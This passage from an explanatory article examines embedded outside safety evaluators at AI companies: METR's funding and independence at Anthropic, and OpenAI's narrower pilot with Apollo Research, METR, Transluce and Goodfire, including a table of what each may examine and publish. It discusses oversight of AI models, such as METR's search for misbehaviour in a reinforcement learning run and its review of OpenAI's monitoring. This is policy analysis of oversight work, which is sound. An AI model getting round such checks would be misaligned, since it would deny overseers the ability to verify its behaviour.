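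METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its services, but it does accept tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided tokens for its "evaluations, research, and engineering". METR has to use a model to test it, but free use for its other work is a benefit that a company could withdraw. Donations make METR less dependent on free tokens. In August 2026, it said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

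In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably not allow this. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the research organisation RAND, to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but admits that this can't be proved.

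METR's small size is another problem. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people METR now has inside Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff, and it also has work to do at OpenAI.

Gyges's best argument is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The company compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners away. Gyges also calls the comparison a lie intended to sabotage regulation, but offers no direct evidence of that intent.

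These ties are good reasons for a government to appoint or fund evaluators itself, but they don't show that METR's findings are worthless. In November, METR published a review of Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the review worried people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. An evaluator that only wanted to protect Anthropic would probably not have published that review. The evaluators also have some protection, because Anthropic would attract attention if it removed METR soon after a critical report.

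### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares two of these arrangements with two at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three exceptions | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
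| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their alignment | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

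METR's work at OpenAI is much narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities. A second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to an adviser's. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

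Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

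Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired researchers, wrote that he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Because Altman had already promised employee-like access, Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment teams.

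OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. That may well be true, because those commitments fall short of what Altman asked for.

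The programme is still better than OpenAI's earlier practice in some ways. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that outside testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything from their pre-release testing. Under the new terms, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. These terms do not fulfil Altman's pledge, but OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it is too early to say that it has broken the pledge.

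Advisers would also need enough time to use better access. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo's four months should allow a much more careful study.

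The most important gap, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei put that task first when he described what embedded evaluators are for. OpenAI and Transluce plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.
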